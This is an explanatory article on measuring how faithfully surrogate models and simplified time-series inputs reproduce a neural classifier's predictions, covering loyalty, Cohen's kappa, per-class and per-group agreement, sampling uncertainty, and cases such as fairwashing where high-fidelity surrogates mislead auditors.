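# Explanation complexity and loyalty in surrogate explanations of neural classifiers

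## Two kinds of stand-in for a neural classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. For example, it might classify the recorded voltage of a heartbeat as "normal" or "abnormal", or a loan application as "approve" or "reject". Developers collect inputs whose correct classes they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the function's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the returned classes mostly match the known ones. In a neural network, the function consists of layers of simple arithmetic steps, and each layer's results feed the next.

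Anyone who has the network can look at every one of those steps, but there are so many that the network is hard to understand. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) attribute the opacity of deep networks to complex architectures with millions of learned parameters. A single parameter seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise, and the predicted class depends on all of them together. Even when networks were much smaller, Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, called the representations they learn "usually incomprehensible to humans".

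One option is to train a readable model, such as a short decision tree, which is a series of questions about the input that ends in a class. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) agree with those who prefer readable models wherever they work, but add that more complex models often predict better. Complex models can still be explained post hoc, using a separate procedure that helps people understand the trained network's predictions without changing the network. Many such procedures need only "black-box" access, meaning the ability to feed in an input and read off the class.

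Some post hoc explanations give each input feature a score. Others replace a complicated object with a simpler one, and an obvious check for these is whether the predicted class stays the same. A prediction involves a model and an input, so an explanation can replace either one.

### Replacing the model or replacing the input

Write f for the original classifier, x for an input and f(x) for the class that f returns.

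A surrogate model, g, is a separate, simpler model that receives the same input as f. To build one, a developer picks a set of inputs, runs f on each, and trains g to predict the resulting classes rather than the true ones. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, for example, queried a trained network and grew a decision tree from its outputs. Rule lists and linear models with only a few non-zero weights are other common choices for g. A person can then reason with g directly instead of querying f. The check compares the two models' outputs, g(x) and f(x), on the same input.

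A simplified input leaves the model unchanged. Some procedure A removes detail from the input x, and the original classifier f takes the result, A(x), as input. Here the check compares f(A(x)) with f(x). The person sees A(x) and a class, usually for a few typical examples, and has to work out from these what the network responds to, without being given a rule.

A mismatch means something different in each case. If g(x) differs from f(x), the surrogate misdescribes the network at x, and someone who followed the tree to its leaf would expect a class that the network does not return. The mismatch does not show which of the two classes is correct. If the network wrongly rejects a loan application, for example, the surrogate should reject it too, even though approval was the right decision. In the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched a network's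 outputs but predicted the data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. High agreement therefore supports claims about the network's behaviour but gives little information about the structure in the data that makes the network accurate.

If f(A(x)) differs from f(x), the substitution of A(x) for x has failed, since both classes are genuine outputs of f and no second model is involved. Removing the detail moved the input into another class, so the person is now looking at a shape that the network classifies differently from the original. Labelling the picture does not fix this, because the label f(x) is false of the picture, while the label f(A(x)) is correct but leaves a picture that no longer illustrates the prediction it was supposed to explain.

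Some methods use both operations, and we can classify them by what the person reads. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of any classifier. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, runs the classifier on the shortened versions, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The shortened texts are simplified inputs of a sort, but they are used only to train the linear model. The person reads the linear model's weights, so LIME's explanation is a surrogate.

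An abductive explanation is related to a simplified input but stricter. Vidal and Ferry describe it as a minimal set of facts about an input that guarantees the same prediction whatever values the remaining features take. A simplified input does not guarantee this, because it fills in the missing detail in only one way and the prediction is checked only for that version.

A global surrogate is meant to imitate f over the whole range of inputs, whereas a local surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, is meant to imitate f only near one chosen input. A simpler g can usually match f well in this smaller region (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding surrogate explanations*), but the explanation holds for fewer inputs.

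### Simplifying a time series

The meaning of "stripping detail" depends on the kind of data. For time series it has an exact definition, which Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) use throughout the experiments in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*. They chose time series partly because people find them harder to read than images or text. A reader may understand a sentence with words missing but get very little from even a complete plot of a hundred measurements.

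A time series is a sequence of n measurements in order of time. Each can be drawn as a point, with the time on the horizontal axis and the measured value on the vertical one. To simplify the series, keep some of the points and drop the others. Then join each kept point to the next with a straight line, and give every dropped time step the value that the line has at that time. If two neighbouring kept points lie at times a and b with values u and v, the new value at a time t between them is

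u + (v − u) × (t − a) / (b − a).

Each straight line between two neighbouring kept points is a segment, so a simplification that keeps k points has k − 1 segments.

Marti-Perez and colleagues draw an example with a series of 24 time steps, numbered 0 to 23. The simplification keeps the five points at times 0, 9, 13, 19 and 23 and joins them with four straight segments, which determine the other 19 values. If the original series were 2 at time 9 and 6 at time 13 (invented numbers), the simplified series would be 3, 4 and 5 at times 10, 11 and 12, regardless of the original values at those times.

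The five kept points already determine the whole drawing, but a network trained on series of 24 values requires 24 numbers as input. Filling in the dropped values gives the simplified series the same length as the original, so f runs on it without any change and f(A(x)) can be compared with f(x).

In the example, the first and last time steps are among the kept points, so the lines cover the full range. *Optimal Robust Simplifications for Explaining Time Series Classifications* (Telle, Ferri and Håvardstun, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, lets the first and last lines extend past the outermost kept points to the ends of the series. The simplified series still has the same length as the original, but its end values may differ.

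The definition does not specify which points to keep. A simplification algorithm chooses them, and Marti-Perez and colleagues compare four such algorithms. All four choose points from the geometry of the series, without using the classifier. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker, which produced the 24-step example, keeps a point if it lies far enough from the straight line that would otherwise replace it. An algorithm of this kind can therefore remove a bump because it is small, even if that bump decides the class, and the only way to detect the change is to run f on the simplified series.

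### What simplicity costs

Shorter explanations are easier to understand, but a shorter stand-in can capture less of what the network's predictions depend on, so it tends to predict a different class from the network more often. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly notes that surrogates that capture a model's behaviour more accurately often become more complex and harder to read.

The first kind of stand-in is a decision tree. In a toy example, Poyiadzi and colleagues approximate a black-box classifier with trees of different sizes and compare the predicted classes on a grid of points covering the range of the data. A tree with seven leaves, at most five questions deep, agrees with the black box on 92% of the points. It gets the other 8% wrong because each leaf assigns one class to one region, and seven regions can only roughly trace the boundary between the classes. More leaves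 would let the tree follow the boundary more closely, but would also give the reader more branches to keep in mind.

ECG200 is a public time-series dataset of heartbeat recordings with 96 measurements each. Marti-Perez and colleagues trained a neural network to sort the recordings into two classes, then simplified 100 of them at many levels of detail. With the algorithm that did best on average over all their datasets, simplifications averaging three segments kept the network's original class for 80% of the heartbeats. Reaching 85% took an average of six segments, 90% took ten and 95% took twelve. Three segments are easier to take in than twelve, but about one simplification in five changes class, compared with one in twenty at twelve segments. Which is better depends on the reader and on how much harm a wrong impression would do.

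### Fidelity, faithfulness and loyalty

Researchers use several words for agreement with the original classifier, and they use them inconsistently. "Fidelity" is the oldest in this line of work. Craven and Shavlik reported in 1995 that their trees kept "a high level of fidelity" to the networks they came from, and studies of surrogate models have mostly kept the word. Poyiadzi and colleagues use "accuracy" as a synonym, which can be confusing because they mean agreement with the black box, not with the true classes. Researchers have recently applied "fidelity" to much larger stand-ins too. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), the surrogate is an open language model that researchers study in place of a closed one, and predictions are only one of the levels at which the two might agree.

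"Faithfulness" is used more loosely. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" interchangeably within a paragraph. Vidal and Ferry set a much stronger requirement, that a faithful surrogate g must equal f on every input in the domain of interest. They call a surrogate that agrees with f only on a finite set of inputs "empirical". Dembinsky and colleagues use faithfulness for the technical correctness of any explanation, as opposed to its plausibility, or how convincing it looks to people. Usage also varies among the earlier reviews in their table. Six have "fidelity" among their headings for what makes a good explanation, five have "faithfulness", and none has both.

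The term "loyalty" came later, from a neighbouring field. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied ways of compressing BERT, a language model, into faster versions. They defined "label loyalty" as the share of inputs on which the compressed model predicts the same label as the original. Two of their six-layer versions had the same accuracy on one test set, 81.1%, but one matched the original's label on 87.7% of inputs and the other on 89.2%. Label loyalty compares g(x) with f(x), just as one would for a surrogate, although the compressed models are not meant to explain BERT.

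Marti-Perez and colleagues do not cite that work and may well have chosen the word independently. They apply it to simplified inputs, comparing f(A(x)) with f(x), and pair it with "complexity", which for them reflects the number of segments. The method in their own earlier paper, by Telle and colleagues, accepted a simplification only if the classifier gave it the same class as the original, so there was no rate of agreement to measure. The 2025 paper drops this condition and counts how often the class stays the same. Loyalty counted this way is the same kind of quantity as a surrogate's fidelity when fidelity means agreement in predicted class. Both are the share of inputs for which the stand-in leads to the class that the original classifier gives to the original input.

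## Measuring loyalty to the original's predictions

Over a set P of inputs, Marti-Perez and colleagues define loyalty as

loyalty = |{x in P : f(A(x)) = f(x)}| / |P|,

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". If 93 of 100 simplified heartbeats get the class that the network gave to the full recordings, loyalty is 0.93. With g(x) in place of f(A(x)), the formula gives a surrogate's label agreement, the plainest form of fidelity. The true classes appear nowhere in the formula, so anyone who can query the classifier can compute it, even on inputs that nobody has labelled. It concerns predictions only, and *Surrogate Fidelity* found that models can agree in these without agreeing on which parts of the input matter.

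The fraction is easy to interpret, but it can be high simply because the network puts most inputs in one class. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 heartbeats as normal and 10 as abnormal. A crude simplification turns every recording into nearly the same straight line, which the network classifies as normal. Loyalty is then 0.90, even though the prediction has changed for all 10 abnormal heartbeats.

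### Correcting for chance agreement

Marti-Perez and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which applies a statistic called Cohen's kappa to the same pairs of predictions:

kappa loyalty = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, which is just loyalty, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. *Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026), an astronomy paper that uses kappa to score classifiers, gives the usual formula for p_e. Applied to stand-ins, it is

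p_e = (n_A × m_A + n_B × m_B + …) / N²,

where N is the number of inputs, n_A is the number that the original puts in class A, and m_A is the number of stand-ins that end up in A. This is the agreement that would remain on average if someone shuffled the stand-ins' classes at random among the inputs. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if the stand-ins tend towards different classes.

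For the flattened heartbeats, p_e = (90 × 100 + 10 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.90. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

A gentler simplification preserves the class of 85 of the 90 A's and 8 of the 10 B's. The other five A's move to B and the other two B's move to A, so 87 stand-ins are in A and 13 in B. Loyalty is 0.93, and p_e = (90 × 87 + 10 × 13) / 10,000 = 0.796. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796), or about 0.66. The two simplifications have similar loyalty (0.90 and 0.93) but clearly different kappas.

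Percent agreement and kappa can rank results in opposite orders. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. The classifiers agreed in 82.3% of cases on one type of test prompt, with a kappa of 0.35, and in 80.8% of cases on another, with a higher kappa of 0.42.

Kappa becomes erratic when one class is very rare. Suppose the network puts 98 of 100 inputs in class A and 2 in class B, and the surrogate agrees on all the A's. Kappa is 1 if the surrogate also agrees on both B's, 0.66 if it agrees on one and 0 if it agrees on neither, while loyalty only falls from 1 to 0.99 to 0.98. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which measures how often two models give research papers the same label, describes this sharp fall as a known paradox and also reports Gwet's AC1, an alternative that stays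 stable when one label dominates.

With two classes, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the original's and the stand-in's shares of class A. For the flattened heartbeats, q is 0.95, so chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. AC1 is stable here because it barely changes when the stand-in loses the rare class, which is the failure that kappa exposes. It seems better to keep kappa and state how many inputs the rare class contains.

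A high kappa also does not guarantee that the surrogate predicts every class. Suppose the original puts 48 inputs in A, 48 in B and 4 in C. The surrogate matches it on every A and B but assigns all four C inputs to A, so it never predicts C. Loyalty is 0.96, and kappa is 0.92 because A and B are balanced and make up nearly all of the inputs.

In the extreme case, a classifier returns the same class for every input. Simplified inputs then get that class too, however little of the original is left, so loyalty is 1. Chance agreement is also 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. This seems right, because we cannot tell from constant predictions whether a simplification preserved anything. A surrogate model's loyalty to such a classifier can still be below 1. If the original always returns A and the surrogate returns A for 70% of inputs, observed and chance agreement are both 0.70 and kappa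 is 0.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained models to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam, using only features that carried no information about race. All the models predicted a single class, and the differences in fidelity between racial groups dropped to zero, but the researchers point out that the explanations were trivial.

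### Agreement within each class

A more direct way to find a lost class is to compute agreement separately for each one. Poyiadzi and colleagues report a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate for their surrogates, both measured against the black box. With B as the positive class, the true-positive rate is the share of the original's B's that the surrogate also puts in B. The true-negative rate is the same share for the A's. Both rates work equally well for simplified inputs, and for the two sets of heartbeats they give:

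| Measure | All 100 stand-ins in A | 85 A's and 8 B's keep their class |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Kappa loyalty | 0 | 0.66 |
| True-positive rate (B) | 0 | 0.80 |
| True-negative rate (A) | 1.00 | 0.94 |

These rates are calculated over the inputs that the original puts in each class, but someone who uses a surrogate starts from the surrogate's class. In the right-hand column, 13 stand-ins are in B, and the original's prediction is also B for only 8 of them. If these were a surrogate's predictions, a person who read "abnormal" off the surrogate would be right about the network 62% of the time, which is the precision for class B, even though the true-positive rate is 80%. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, some researchers use precision to score individual rules, and others compute fidelity class by class for imbalanced data. Some of these class-by-class scores group inputs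 by their true labels, and others by the black box's predictions. The two groupings can give the same surrogate different scores, so a study has to state which it used.

### Agreement in predicted probabilities

Most neural classifiers compute a probability for each class and return the class with the highest one. Loyalty depends only on the returned class, so a small change in probability can lower it while a large change leaves it unaffected. With two classes, A and B, if simplifying an input moves the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.49, the class changes and the input counts as a failure. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the class stays the same and the input counts as a full success, even though the simplification has removed nearly everything that made the network confident. A person who studies the simplified input as a typical A is then looking at a borderline case.

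Measures of distance between probabilities give the opposite result. The squared difference is 0.0004 for the move from 0.51 to 0.49 and 0.23 for the move from 0.99 to 0.51. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it gives about 0.0002 and 0.22 for the same moves. The paper calls this distance "fidelity" and notes that lower fidelity is therefore better. Readers comparing fidelity scores from different papers need to check whether higher or lower is better.

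Conversely, distances can miss disagreements about the predicted class. If a network gave every input a probability of 0.51 and every surrogate gave 0.49, the average squared difference would be only 0.0004, but loyalty would be 0 with a classification threshold of 0.5. Anyone who acts on the surrogate's class, such as a loan officer, would be misled every time.

R² puts the squared differences on a relative scale. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, create randomly changed copies z of an input and compute

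R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − m)²,

where f(z) and g(z) now stand for the numerical outputs of the original and the surrogate, and m is the average of f(z) over the copies. A perfect surrogate scores 1. A surrogate that always returns m scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score, with no lower limit.

Because the denominator measures how much f varies around the input, R² can be very low where f is nearly flat. If f alternates between 0.90 and 0.92 and the surrogate always gives 0.93, the error never exceeds 0.03 and every class matches, but R² is −4. If f alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 and the surrogate gives 0.3 and 0.7, each error is 0.2, but R² is 0.75. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos average R² over inputs, and a few flat regions can dominate such an average. For example, nine scores of 0.9 and one of −4 average 0.41.

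R² can also be high for a surrogate that wrongly predicts how the classifier responds to changes in its inputs. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, tested whether a local regression could predict how far one feature must change before the classifier's decision flips. For one diabetes prediction, the regression implied that glucose, on a rescaled axis, had to fall by 0.512. Querying the network gave a true figure of 0.557, an error of 0.045. The researchers accepted errors below 0.25. In one experiment on income data, their regressions had an average adjusted R² of 0.97 (adjusted for the number of terms) and got 98% of the classes right, but only 59% of the estimated changes were within the accepted error. The regressions fitted their sampled points well on the whole, but those points did not always represent the region up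 to the decision boundary, which a regression must fit well to estimate the change accurately.

### LIME's distance-weighted loss

LIME fits its linear model by minimising a weighted sum of squared differences. Ribeiro and colleagues write the loss for an input x as

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z'))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here z is a changed copy of x, and z' is its simplified description, for example a list of which words are still present. D is the distance from x, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight π falls off with distance. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has weight 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has weight 0.018. Each distant copy counts for little, but fifty copies at distance 2 together outweigh a single copy at distance 0.5.

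This loss has no natural scale as a measure of fidelity. It is a sum, so it grows with the number of copies, and changing σ changes its value even if f and g stay the same. It is also computed on the copies used to fit g, so it measures g's fit to its training data. A low overall loss does not guarantee that g gives the same class as f at x itself.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how faithful each explanation is and showing the estimate to the user. White and d'Avila Garcez object that LIME as released displays the regression's weights but not its predicted values, so users cannot see how far those values are from the classifier's. When they extracted the predicted values for an example from LIME's online tutorial, about 20% differed from the classifier's probabilities by more than 0.4.

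### How many inputs, and which ones

Each of these scores is an estimate from a sample. Marti-Perez and colleagues define P as a random, representative subset of the inputs the classifier is expected to receive. In their experiments, they drew 100 series from each dataset, kept the class proportions, and reused the same 100 at every level of simplification.

A hundred inputs leave a fair amount of uncertainty. If the share that agrees is p in a sample of n, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the share in the whole population, is

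(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a surrogate matches the original's predictions on 95 of 100 inputs, the 95% confidence interval for its loyalty runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. For 90 matches out of 100, it runs from 0.83 to 0.94, so the two intervals overlap. Even a surrogate that matches on all 100 could have a true loyalty of 0.96. With 950 matches out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 0.93 and 0.96.

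The sample is even smaller for a rare class. Of 10 abnormal heartbeats, 8 kept their class, which gives an interval from 0.49 to 0.94, too wide to be very informative. One of the datasets in Marti-Perez and colleagues' comparison has 37 classes, so a sample of 100 contains fewer than three inputs per class on average, which is not enough to estimate loyalty for a single class.

Comparisons between two methods can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest if both methods run on the same inputs. The comparison then depends on the inputs where they differ. Suppose one method keeps the class of 95 inputs and another keeps the class of 90 of those 95. They differ on five inputs, all in favour of the first method. Two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, one time in sixteen, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% threshold.

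The interval accounts for random sampling variation, but not for drawing inputs from the wrong distribution. Poyiadzi and colleagues measured their tree's 92% agreement with the black box on an even grid, which they used for illustration and do not recommend in general. Real inputs are seldom spread evenly. If the tree disagrees with the black box throughout a strip along the class boundary and nowhere else, and that strip covers 8% of the grid but contains 20% of real inputs, the same tree has a loyalty of 0.92 on the grid and 0.80 on real inputs.

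A local surrogate's score can depend heavily on the neighbourhood chosen for the test. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) fitted LIME to three predictions on a dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents. They kept each surrogate fixed and measured its agreement with the classifier inside spheres of different sizes around the input. Agreement was clearly worse in small spheres than in large ones, although a local explanation should agree best near the input. Testing only in a large sphere would have hidden this problem. LIME had drawn its training points from the whole range of the data, and its straight line followed the overall slope of the boundary instead of the nearby part.

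Laugel and colleagues tested LIME on five datasets and found that its average local fidelity ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. A surrogate trained on points around the nearest part of the decision boundary scored between 0.79 and 0.98.

Poyiadzi and colleagues found the opposite, with agreement generally rising as the neighbourhood shrank. The two results are compatible because Laugel and colleagues tested one surrogate at many radii, while Poyiadzi and colleagues trained new surrogates for every radius. They trained 500 at each radius, each on a different random draw of 200 points. Scores varied between draws, somewhat more at larger radii. One feature's weight went from negative to positive as the radius changed, so a reader would draw opposite conclusions about that feature depending on the radius chosen beforehand.

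LIME's measured fidelity to a single network can vary greatly with kernel width. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) measured the typical gap between LIME's output and a neural network's predicted probability, using the square root of the average squared difference. On a wine dataset, the gap was 0.064 at a kernel width of 0.1, 0.499 at LIME's default width (about 2.7 for these data), and 0.811 at a width of 4. The width affected both how LIME weighted its training points and where Shrestha and colleagues drew their 50,000 test points, so the differences reflect changes in both the surrogate and the test.

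The smallest possible neighbourhood is the explained input alone, and high fidelity can be automatic there. Balagopalan and colleagues scored their local explanations only at that input. One of the methods, SHAP, splits a prediction into feature contributions that add up to the classifier's output, so its fidelity was 100% by construction as long as it used all the features. LIME also came close to 100% when the researchers spread its training points very widely, because the few points near the input then had nearly all the weight. Neither result shows that the explanation holds for any other input.

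### Groups of people

Average agreement can hide low agreement for one group of people, just as it can hide a lost class. Balagopalan and colleagues trained neural networks on four public datasets, explained them with a small decision tree, a generalised additive model (a sum of one curve per feature) and LIME, and computed label agreement separately for each sex or racial group. The table shows how far agreement for the worst-served group fell below the overall average, in percentage points.

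| Prediction (groups compared) | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending (race) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of the gaps are small, but those on the bar exam data are not, and the overall average doesn't show them. A group's distance from the average can also understate the gap between groups. On the income data, LIME's agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, although the worse-served sex was only 6.9 points below average. The worse-served sex must therefore have made up about two-thirds of the sample, pulling the average towards its own level, so the group with the poorest explanations can be the majority.

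The measured difference in loyalty between groups also depends on the choice of measure. When Balagopalan and colleagues used a tree to explain a logistic regression model of deaths in intensive care, label agreement differed by only 1.2 points between the sexes. But that model put 96% of patients in one class, which leaves label agreement little room to vary. The difference was 8.1 points when they used AUROC, the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random patient from the original's positive class than to one from its negative class.

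Unequal loyalty across groups can make a biased classifier look fair. Suppose a network approves loans for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and a surrogate approves the same people plus 15 more women. Loyalty is 1 for the men, 0.85 for the women and 0.925 overall. The gap in approval rates is 20 points in the network but 5 in the surrogate, so an auditor who inspected only the surrogate would miss most of it. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the gap always changes by exactly the difference between the two groups' average signed errors. Because signed errors can cancel, a surrogate that wrongly approves ten women and wrongly rejects ten others leaves the gap unchanged, although loyalty for women is only 0.80.

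Some of these differences come from the data and the original model, not only from the explanation method. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated two groups, introduced one problem at a time, and explained the resulting classifiers with LIME. The problems were removing part of the disadvantaged group's range from the training data, making the same feature predict the outcome differently in each group, and leaving out a relevant feature. All three increased the disparity in explanation quality, more so for neural networks than for linear models. This may be why repairs to the explanation method alone have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME with extra weight on the examples it had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of four datasets.

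Explanations can also differ in complexity between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) used pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and warns that one group may get explanations that are both less faithful and harder to understand. Balagopalan and colleagues found that gaps in local fidelity tended to grow when the explanation used fewer features, so shortening an explanation may reduce fidelity more for some groups than for others.

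Checking whether loyalty differs between groups of inputs takes more data than estimating its overall average. A study that tests at the usual 5% significance level needs about 140 inputs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between loyalties of 0.95 and 0.85.

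## What agreement in predictions does not show

Suppose a small decision tree matches a loan network on 97% of a test sample, and the tree rejects one applicant because of a low income. A reader might conclude that the network rejected the applicant for the same reason. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The tree and the network return the same class for nearly every input in the sample.
2. They also agree on nearly every other input that the reader cares about.
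3. Models that agree on all these inputs get their classes from the same features, combined in roughly the same way.
4. The tree is small enough for the reader to see which features it uses.

A loyalty of 0.97 shows that the surrogate's predictions closely match the network's on the sample. It is also evidence that they will match closely on new inputs from the same population. But loyalty compares only the classes the two models return, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the network used income to make its decision.

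Using simplified inputs avoids part of this problem because there is no second model whose features could differ from the network's. But it relies on the doubtful assumption that the network responds to the simplified input for the same reason it responded to the original.

### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate two properties that are often both called "faithfulness". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's own. Their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness requires the values that the explanation assigns to each layer to be close to those the network computes there, for inputs from a given distribution.

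A decision tree assigns no values to the network's layers, so its fidelity measures only how well its predictions match the network's. The field's vocabulary obscures this. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of mathematical definitions, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define fidelity as capturing the model's true decision-making process. A score computed from predictions cannot show that a surrogate meets this definition.

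Sometimes the two processes clearly differ. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) studies DeBERTa, a language model that scores students' writing from the text. The surrogates were random forests (large collections of decision trees) that received only measurable characteristics of each response, not the text itself, yet they reproduced DeBERTa's scores with an R² between 0.81 and 0.95. The paper treats fidelity as a prerequisite for interpreting a surrogate. This seems right, because a surrogate with low fidelity is no guide to the network, though one with high fidelity may not be either.

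### Two features that always agree

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) gives a short proof that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still use different features from the original classifier. Let x₁ be a feature that people consider acceptable and x₂ one that they consider prohibited, where x₁ is normally distributed around 0 and x₂ always equals x₁. The original classifier returns 1 if x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The surrogate applies the same rule to x₁, so their predictions always match.

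| | x₁ | x₂ | Original | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An input from the data | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Another input from the data | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same input after someone raises x₁ | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The surrogate and the classifier predict the same class on every input that the data can contain, so fidelity and kappa are both 1, and agreement is complete within each class and each group of people. Yet the surrogate uses the wrong feature, x₁ instead of x₂. If 1 means "approve", a rejected applicant who relies on the surrogate and raises only x₁ will be rejected again. If x₁ and x₂ became independent, agreement would fall to 0.5.

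The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the surrogate and the original agree on a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of inputs, which is 0.955 for ρ = 0.99 and 0.86 for ρ = 0.9. Several weaker features together can also stand in for the prohibited one. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a bound for this case. Suppose the best surrogate of any kind disagrees with the original on 1% of inputs, and the best model without the prohibited feature, however complicated, disagrees with it on 2%. Suppose also that leaving the prohibited feature out of a readable surrogate for that second model lowers the surrogate's fidelity by 1 point. Then some readable surrogate without the prohibited feature disagrees with the original on at most 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 6% of inputs.

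The same confusion can make a model look worse than it is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a system that uses only age and criminal history. The COMPAS formula is secret, so it remains uncertain whether COMPAS is such a system.

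### Misleading surrogates and user trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such surrogates change people's judgement. They had records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court, and most wanted it to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, along with three surrogates made of if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

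| What the student saw | Race and gender in the rules | Jail terms and missed court dates in the rules | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The surrogates' fidelities differ by less than two points, so they are almost no help in identifying which surrogates mislead. The researchers had told all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this evidently did little to help. With only about ten students per version, the percentages are rough, but the gap between one in ten and seven or more in ten is too large to attribute to chance. The "black box" was a set of readable rules rather than a neural network, because some students had to judge it directly. In a follow-up, six other students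 could view different explanations of the same model, and only one of the six trusted it.

In later experiments, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*) showed 818 non-experts loan decisions explained with LIME, SHAP and similar tools. When the model was biased, people who understood the explanation better noticed more bias and trusted the model less. This fits the bail study, where students who saw race and gender in the rules withheld their trust.

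In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Some participants also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates, which were all correct but irrelevant to how the model worked. These participants agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Only three of the 83 gave a partly correct account of what drove the predictions. None of the added material was a surrogate, so the study didn't test fidelity directly, but it suggests that readers won't spot a wrong reason by themselves.

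### Surrogates that look fairer than the original

A surrogate can hide a prohibited feature while matching nearly every prediction. It can also hide unfair outcomes, by disagreeing with the original about a few well-chosen people. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company that expects an audit and looks for a surrogate that is fairer than its real model. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

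(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × K.

Disagreement is 1 minus fidelity, unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and K is the number of rules. The settings β and λ control how much the search favours fair-looking lists and short ones. The researchers picked the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the original.

On census data, the original model predicted incomes above $50,000 at rates that differed by 0.13 between women and men. The chosen list had a difference of 0.058 and a fidelity of 0.908. On data about reoffending, the difference between racial groups was 0.17 for the original and 0.080 for the list, but the list's fidelity was only 0.748, which ought to make any auditor suspicious. The main experiments explained random forests, and a neural network appeared only in an appendix.

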